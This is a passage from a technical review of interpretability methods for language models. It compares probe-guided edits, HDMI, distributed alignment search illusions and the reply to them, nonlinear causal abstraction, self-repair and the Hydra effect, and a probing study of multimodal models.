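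Linear validation probes ranked the methods much the same way as the main MLP probes did in BERT and Pythia-160M. This suggests that the nonlinear methods did not score well merely because MLP probes may detect the same patterns they do. Canby and colleagues suggest instead that models encode number nonlinearly in their middle layers and make it linear by the end, where the output step needs it in that form. In Pythia-160M, the linear methods were less reliable in the middle layers than in the first and last, as this explanation predicts. GPT-2 does not fit the explanation, because the reliability of INLP and AlterRep dropped sharply in its final layer.

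For every method, stronger settings generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. This trade-off was smallest for nonlinear methods on models other than BERT, where selectivity fell little as completeness rose. The warning about collateral damage is therefore justified, but a more expressive probe does not always make the trade-off worse.

### Does a more reliable edit have a larger effect?

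Canby and colleagues also put the edited final-layer activations back into the model and measured how often it still preferred the correct verb. Before the edits, BERT was right 98.62 percent of the time. More complete edits usually reduced accuracy more, and the counterfactual methods could eliminate nearly all correct answers. They take this as a sign that completeness is a useful measure.

Part of the relation follows from the different goals of the two kinds of edit. A model with no information about grammatical number would still be right about half the time, so even a perfect removal should reduce accuracy by only about half as much as a perfect reversal. Comparing edits with the same goal is therefore more informative.

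As ε grew, the nonlinear methods continued to lower accuracy after their reliability had peaked, because they were now changing much more than the subject's number. A researcher who chose the setting with the largest effect on behaviour would therefore get an edit that was less selective than it needed to be. Choosing the setting with validation probes avoids this.

Reliability at a layer also does not measure whether the model uses number there. Canby and colleagues edited only the position where the model predicts the verb. Their validation probes could decode number at that position in earlier layers too, but Lasri and colleagues found that removing it from this position in BERT made almost no difference before layer 9. A highly reliable edit in layer 4 may therefore change an encoding that BERT does not need.

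In the final layer, the probe may be detecting the verb form the model will predict rather than the subject's number. That prediction is nearly complete by then, and it matches the subject's number in more than 98 percent of BERT's test sentences. Sentences where the model predicts the wrong verb form would help to separate the two, because the output of a probe for the subject's number should then differ from the number of the predicted verb.

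The experiment measures selectivity more narrowly than the definition suggests. It checks only one other property, the grammatical number of a noun other than the subject, and about 83 percent of the sentences have no noun that can be used for this. An edit could get a perfect score by leaving that noun's number unchanged, even if it destroyed the subject's meaning or the verb's tense. According to Canby and colleagues, the RAVEL benchmark provides a similar test for swaps, but it requires pairs of inputs that differ in a single property.

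### Can a probe judge an activation without number?

The low completeness of INLP may be partly due to how the study measures removal. In an English sentence with a present-tense verb, the subject is always singular or plural. The training data for the validation probes therefore includes no activations without number, and nothing in that training makes the probes assign equal probabilities to singular and plural when number is absent.

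Canby and colleagues defend equal probabilities as the goal because the language model is frozen. A new classifier trained on edited activations will probably learn which value is more common and guess that one, but neither the language model nor a validation probe can adapt in this way. Canby and colleagues therefore argue that if the activation no longer favours either value, the probe should not favour one either.

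But a validation probe may have learned which value is more common. Its training data kept the original proportions of singular and plural subjects, and 69.8 percent of test-set subjects are singular. If the probe predicted those proportions whenever an activation contained no information about number, its probabilities would be about 0.70 for singular and 0.30 for plural. A perfect removal would then have a completeness of only 0.60. Training the validation probes on equal numbers of singular and plural subjects would remove this problem.

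The edit also may not leave an activation where the probe's probability is 0.5. INLP sets the activation's component along each direction to zero, but the point halfway between singular and plural may lie elsewhere, as Karvonen and Marks found for race and gender. Suppose the probe's total, w·h + b, is 1.6 after INLP. The probe would then output a probability of 0.83 for every activation that ended up at that point. This would look like incomplete removal even though the probe could no longer distinguish singular from plural.

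Belrose et al. and Dobrzeniecka et al. avoided this problem by training new probes on the edited activations. A new probe tests whether any linear information remains, while a frozen probe tests whether it remains in its usual form. If an edit moved grammatical number to a direction the frozen probe had not learned, only the new probe would find it. The frozen probe is more like the model, which is also not retrained after the edit, but the model may use the activation differently. Reporting both results would show whether INLP scored 0.33 because number information survived or because the validation probe could not handle the edited activations.

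Counterfactual interventions are easier to judge because singular and plural activations both occur naturally, but their scores can still be too high. A logistic probe becomes more confident the further an activation moves past its boundary, so an edit that exaggerates grammatical number far beyond its normal range gets a completeness close to 1. Completeness detects problems with activations that match no possible sentence only when those problems disrupt the validation probe's predictions.

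### Editing without a probe

In all these methods, the result depends on the quality of the probe that guides the edit. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, replace that probe with the model's own output step. Their method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), starts with two words that express different values of a property, such as *is* and *are*. It then changes the activation to increase the difference between their logits:

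margin = logit(*are*) − logit(*is*)

In the final layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If w_are and w_is are the two lists of weights, the gradient of the margin is simply the difference between them:

h_new = h + α(w_are − w_is)

Suppose w_is = (1, 0), w_are = (0, 1) and h = (2, 1). The logits are 2 for *is* and 1 for *are*, so the model gives *is* the higher probability. A step with α = 1 adds (−1, 1) and gives h = (1, 2), which makes *are* more probable. Khorasani and colleagues prove that no other edit of the same length increases the margin of *are* over *is* more. They take 30 steps with α = 1, but this formula gives the same gradient each time, so in the final layer the steps are equivalent to one step with α = 30.

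Lowering the logit of *is* matters as well as raising that of *are*. If w_is pointed the same way as w_are but were twice as long, an edit designed only to raise *are* would raise *is* more. On the agreement sentences, leaving out the w_is term lowered completeness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.94 to 0.74 and hardly affected selectivity.

The table compares HDMI with three earlier methods on the same kind of Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used.

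| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
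| Pythia-70M | FGSM | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |
| Pythia-70M | PGD | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.609 |

The paper gives PGD's reliability on Pythia-70M as 0.609 in one place and 0.469 in another, but HDMI ranks first with either figure. The lower figure is probably a copying error, since all three scores listed in that place are identical to PGD's scores on Llama.

The size of its advantage over the nonlinear methods is less certain. Canby and colleagues found reliabilities above 0.9 for FGSM in three other Pythia models, compared with 0.61 here. They tried 29 values of ε between 0.005 and 5, whereas Khorasani and colleagues list only 0.5, 1 and 10. A finer search might have improved the results for FGSM and PGD. The models also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

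HDMI also did well on tasks from *CausalGym*, but it was not always best. In Llama, on sentences with a missing subject, its selectivity was 0.47 and its reliability 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM. Many of the perfect selectivity scores on these tasks mean little. The property that the edit should leave unchanged is the type of the most recent preposition, and some tasks appear to contain no prepositions. A validation probe could then always predict "none", and selectivity would be 1 whatever the edit did. This would explain why all four methods have a selectivity of exactly 1 in both models on agreement across an object relative clause.

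### Can an edit that targets the output test what the model uses?

Amnesic probing and AlterRep change a property and then check whether the output changes. HDMI changes the output directly, and a large enough step will switch *is* to *are* whatever the activation encodes, so the switch is not evidence that the model uses number. Khorasani and colleagues evaluate HDMI only by whether a validation probe for number changes its prediction.

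This result shows that the direction separating *are* from *is* in the output also affects the probe's reading of number, which is different from showing that the model uses the information the probe reads. The effect is almost to be expected in the final layer, because a probe can learn to read number from the model's preference between the two verbs. The edit also defines number only through the words chosen to express it. *Are* follows *you* as well as plural nouns, so raising its probability might make the activation resemble one that follows *you* rather than a plural noun.

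A better test would measure outputs that weren't used to construct the edit. If an edit built from *is* and *are* also made the model prefer *walk* to *walks*, or *themselves* to *itself*, grammatical number would more plausibly explain the changes. Khorasani and colleagues also describe an objective with several words for each value, such as *are* and *were* for plural and *is* and *was* for singular, but report no results for it. Words included in that objective couldn't serve as an independent test.

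In one example, they used a version of HDMI for longer texts to change *his* to *her* in a sentence about a boy who took his own bag. The model then began the next sentence with *She*, which they take as a sign that the activation now encodes a different gender. But the model had already written *her*, so it could have inferred *She* from the text. Running the model on the edited text without changing any activations would show how much the intervention contributed.

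HDMI can still help to interpret edits that a probe guides. In the final layer, an edit of length ε changes the margin by:

change in margin = ε · ‖w_are − w_is‖ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the edit and HDMI's direction. HDMI has a cosine of 1, the maximum, so the cosine of any other edit is the share of the maximum effect that it achieves. Each Llama-3-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, so a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. If a probe for grammatical number, trained on subject nouns, gave a direction with a cosine of 0.3, it would shift the verb prediction about twenty times as much as a random edit of the same length. That would be evidence about grammatical number, with HDMI used only to set the scale, because the probe's training never involved the model's output.

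## Experiments in which an intervention gives the wrong answer about use

An edit with high completeness and selectivity changes the intended property and little else, but it can still mislead us about whether the model uses an encoding, and it does so in real language models in two ways. The edit may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, which changes the output and makes an unused encoding look used. Other parts of the model may also compensate for the edit, so the output stays the same even though the model normally uses the encoding.

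### A swap that activates an unused pathway

Mediation analysis swaps the whole value of a neuron or attention head. Later studies often swap only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction v of length 1:

h_new = h + (v·h_other − v·h)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can change the output even if the model never uses the swapped information. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The first, a, encodes whether the subject is singular (1) or plural (−1), but the model doesn't use it. The output depends only on b, which is 0 for every ordinary input.

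We now swap along v = (1, 1)/√2 from the plural activation (−1, 0) into the singular one (1, 0). Their dot products with v are −0.71 and 0.71, so the formula adds −1.41v, or (−1, −1), to the singular activation, which becomes (0, −1).

| Part swapped | New activation | Output (b) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only a | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Only b | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both a and b | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

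The direction combines a number a, which differs between the two inputs but affects nothing, with a number b, which could affect the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call a's direction disconnected and b's direction dormant. Swapping along the combined direction turns the difference in a into a change in b. Swapping the entire activation has no effect, which shows that the first result was wrong.

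Removal can fail in the same way. Deleting the part along v turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), so the output now depends on number although it did not before. The risk depends on how researchers choose the direction. The difference between the class means is (2, 0), and an edit along that direction correctly has no effect. The risk is greater with methods that search for a direction by its effect on the output, because including b helps produce that effect. One such method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until swapping along it changes the output as intended.

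### The same error in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues used DAS on GPT-2 small with sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then stop after words like *John gave a bottle of milk to*. The model should continue with *Mary*, the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

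That MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its output has 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity are therefore disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later in the model. The researchers trained one direction in these neurons and another in the full activation after layer 8, then swapped the activity along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They tested the directions on new names and sentence templates. GPT-2 normally makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. The table shows how much of that preference, measured in log odds, each swap eliminated. A figure above 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

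| Part swapped | Preference eliminated (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP, all neurons | −8 | 0.0 |
| Full activation, direction found by DAS | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Full activation, same direction without the part the main later heads cannot read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Full activation, everything | 123.6 | 54.8 |

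The MLP direction stops looking important once the researchers remove the part of it that cannot influence the output. Swapping all the neurons slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. The direction in the full activation passes both tests. It is also close (cosine similarity 0.78) to the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the names.

Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The success of the swap is therefore very weak evidence of what this MLP learned. They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, whether or not the MLP takes part in the communication.

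They also found misleading directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, such as ones that make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In layers 20 to 35, rewriting a fact with ROME had nearly the same effect as intervening along a single direction, and that intervention stopped working without its disconnected part. This offers a mechanism for Hase and colleagues' observation that ROME succeeds at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

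### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to calling these results illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real activations normally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a correct direction may also have a disconnected part, and removing that part may weaken the direction.

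Wu and colleagues use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third value as the real pathway and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as a misleading direction. Swapping the third value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues remove the part of the third value's direction, (0, 0, 1), that does not affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this new direction raises the output only to 1.8, so by this test the real pathway would be an illusion too.

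The calculation depends on the length of the remaining direction. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which gives an output of 5, the correct value. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but state that it would make the discrepancy larger. The rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues here either, because the misleading direction also gives 5. This network's output depends on only one direction, so removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves that one. In GPT-2, the later layers can depend on up to 768 directions from the MLP, and the test can distinguish good directions from bad ones.

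Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the swap changed only 4.2 percent of answers. They point out that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as eliminating half of a preference. But GPT-2's preference starts at about 33 to 1, and eliminating 46.7 percent of it leaves roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial shift for one direction in one layer. Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction may do nothing more general than produce one particular answer.

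The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the best direction changed 4 percent of answers in the MLP and 70 percent in the full activation. They disagree about how to describe the MLP. In the example with two numbers, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by −1, and swapping along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by +1. One can say that the activation has no pathway for number, or two that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of the true explanation. They find cancellation implausible because it would have to occur in very many layers, and because similar directions exist in an MLP with random weights.

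On either description, swapping the whole MLP does not make GPT-2 choose the other name, so the direction DAS found is poor evidence that the model relies on this layer. Researchers can guard against this error by also swapping the whole component, and by working with the full activation, through which all earlier information at that position must pass.

### Maps that can match a network to almost any algorithm

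DAS at least restricts the search to linear directions. Without that restriction, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They studied causal abstraction, in which an algorithm explains a network if swapping a variable in the algorithm and swapping the matching part of the network always lead to the same output. A map specifies which part of an activation matches which variable, and they allowed this map to be arbitrarily nonlinear.

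Suppose, for example, that a network receives two binary digits and reports whether they differ. At some layer, each of the four possible inputs produces a different activation. Algorithm P stores the first digit at this point and compares it with the second digit later, while algorithm Q has already worked out the answer and stores that. A map matches the network to P by labelling each activation with the two digits, or to Q by labelling it with the answer and the second digit.

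| Input | Label for P | Label for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | same, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | different, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | different, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | same, 1 |

Suppose the current input is (0, 1). To test P, we take the first digit from a run on (1, 0) and keep the second digit, which gives the label (1, 1). The map inserts the activation with that label, and the network outputs "same", as P predicts. To test Q, we take the answer "same" from a run on (0, 0) and keep the second digit, which gives the label (same, 1). The map inserts the same activation as before, and the network again outputs "same", as Q predicts.

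Every other swap works too, so the network matches both algorithms perfectly, although only one of them implies that the network has already computed the answer. The construction requires only that different inputs produce different activations and that the network gives the right outputs, however it computes them.

Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on networks with random initial weights. More than 80 percent of swaps gave the output the algorithm predicted. Since these networks had not learned the task, the map must account for most of the matches.

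Limiting the maps makes the test meaningful, but a test limited to linear maps can miss a property the model encodes nonlinearly. Linearity isn't a full safeguard either, as the direction in GPT-2's randomised MLP shows. The proof applies less directly to nonlinear edits such as FGSM and PGD, because these follow a probe trained to predict grammatical number and are not tuned to produce the predicted verb. Still, the more freedom an edit has, the less its success shows about the model. A useful control would be to fit the same kind of map or edit to an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on random tags, and see how much of the effect remains.

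### Later layers can make up for a removal

The opposite error occurs when a model uses a component but removing it has little effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

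Each layer adds its output to the running activation, so researchers can calculate how much a layer contributes directly to the logit of the predicted word. Removing the layer should lower the logit by at least that much, and by more if later layers depend on it. For most layers, the logit fell by less. Attention layer 20, for example, contributed more than usual after attention layer 18 was removed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

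Late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the word the model is about to predict, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that favoured the word was missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If a layer contributes 2 to a word's logit, losing it without compensation would divide the word's odds against an unaffected competitor by 7.4. With 70 percent restored, the logit falls by only 0.6, which divides the odds by 1.8.

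At some depths, compensation explained nearly all of the variation in the later layers' responses. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92 percent of it, and almost all of the response came from the MLPs. For every layer after the 13th, the later layers made up for only part of the removed contribution on average.

The researchers use a simple rule to show why an unchanged output does not prove that a model doesn't use what was removed. Let the output be x + f, where f is 0 as long as x has its normal value and makes up the difference if x changes. In an ordinary run, the whole output comes from x, but removing x doesn't change the output because f replaces it. This differs from two attention heads that always carry the same information, because f contributes nothing until x is removed. The experiment correctly shows that the model can produce the same output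 without x, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use x.

Researchers can prevent later components from compensating for a removed component by holding them at their original values. This measures the removed component's direct contribution but misses its effects through later components, which may be most of its total effect. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers and left open whether models also compensate for the loss of a particular feature. BERT's later layers recover part-of-speech information after it is removed, which suggests that models sometimes can.

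Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that later components compensate when a single attention head is removed, in several model families and on general text as well as factual prompts. The compensation was partial on average but varied widely. For the same head, later components could make up for almost none of the loss in one sentence and more than all of it in another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

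Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before computing the logits, a model rescales its final activation to a standard size. If removing a head makes the activation shorter, the rescaling enlarges what is left, including everything else that supports the right word, and this can hide part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30 percent of the compensation. How often it occurs also depends on how the head is removed. For one head in Pythia-160M, tested on the tokens where it mattered most, replacing its output with output from other text led to this enlargement on 90.66 percent of those tokens, and replacing it with zeros did so on all of them.

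### Layers that counteract each other in ordinary runs

Compensation may be a side effect of corrections that layers make to each other all the time. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the activation when nobody intervenes. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to undo part of what the previous one added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was absent early in training and developed gradually.

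Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of a layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the next layer responds to it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it entirely often made the next layer add something similar, especially early in the network. They caution that such large changes put the model in states that never occur normally, and that the compensation after removal may have a separate cause.

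This behaviour could distort nudges as well as removals. If the next layer cancels part of a nudge, a weak effect on the output is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the direction. The next layer almost completely reversed a small change along many of the directions in which the previous layer had added most, but strengthened the change by about half along others. Two nudges of the same length could therefore have very different effects for reasons unrelated to the property in question.

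Decodable information may also go unused for another reason. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a word and the next layer, using more context, removes the wrong ones. A probe placed between the two would detect an interpretation that the model is about to remove. They did not test this hypothesis directly. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the pattern, so it can't explain the early results on GPT-2, but it is a reason to be careful when applying the same methods to newer models.

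### Similar probe results, different intervention results

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared probes with interventions to find out whether models trained on both images and text use what they learned from images when they solve spatial problems written in words. They removed the part of each activation that lies along the difference between the model's average text and image representations. If the model uses visual information for spatial reasoning, this should make it worse at following directions on a grid but not at evaluating expressions such as "True and not False".

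As predicted, removing the direction at layer 5 of Meta's Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on the navigation questions by 27.6 points and raised it on the logical expressions by 5.6, a difference of 33.2 points. ByteDance's BAGEL uses one route to understand images and another to generate them, so the researchers calculated a direction for each. The table compares Chameleon with BAGEL, using BAGEL's understanding direction. The first two probes read the whole activation during navigation questions, and the third reads only its component along the direction that the researchers later removed.

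| Measure | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding direction |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: is the end point ahead of or behind the start? (majority rate 67%) | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Probe: is the final distance above the median? (majority rate 50%) | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Probe on one direction: navigation or logic question? (guessing 50%) | 100% | 72.9% |
| Extra loss on spatial tasks after removal | 33.2 points | −7.3 points, not significant |

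Spatial information was about as easy to decode from BAGEL as from Chameleon, but removing the understanding direction did not selectively harm BAGEL's spatial reasoning. Removing 16 related directions reduced performance more on the control tasks (32.3 points) than on the spatial ones (19.7 points).

BAGEL may still use spatial information, since removing its generation direction harmed performance on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on control tasks. That edit is also flawed, because it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by 53.6 points. More fundamentally, the experiment never removed what the first two probes read. The directions it removed separate text from images, and Zhang and colleagues report that such directions are generally poor at indicating where a route ends. A failed removal along one of them therefore does not show whether BAGEL uses its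 encoding of the route.

The positive result in Chameleon is also hard to interpret, despite the 33-point difference. Navigation accuracy fell from 42.0 to 14.4 percent on questions with only two possible answers. A model that had lost only its spatial information and still gave valid answers should be right about half the time. The edit must therefore have caused invalid or consistently wrong answers, even though it left the logical expressions intact. The size of the edit does not explain its effect. In a related test on the first eight layers, Zhang and colleagues scaled 20 random directions to remove as much of the activation as the real one. The real direction produced a difference of 15.2 points between the two kinds of task, while the random ones averaged −1.9 and none matched it.

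The third probe is a poor guide to which direction matters, because the two kinds of question use such different words that almost any direction separates them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, random directions separated them with 82.5 percent accuracy on average, while the direction between text and images did so with 54.0 percent. Yet removing that direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about the arrangement of coloured objects by 75.7 points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 2.0 points. A researcher who used this probe to choose where to intervene would have missed the direction with the largest effect.
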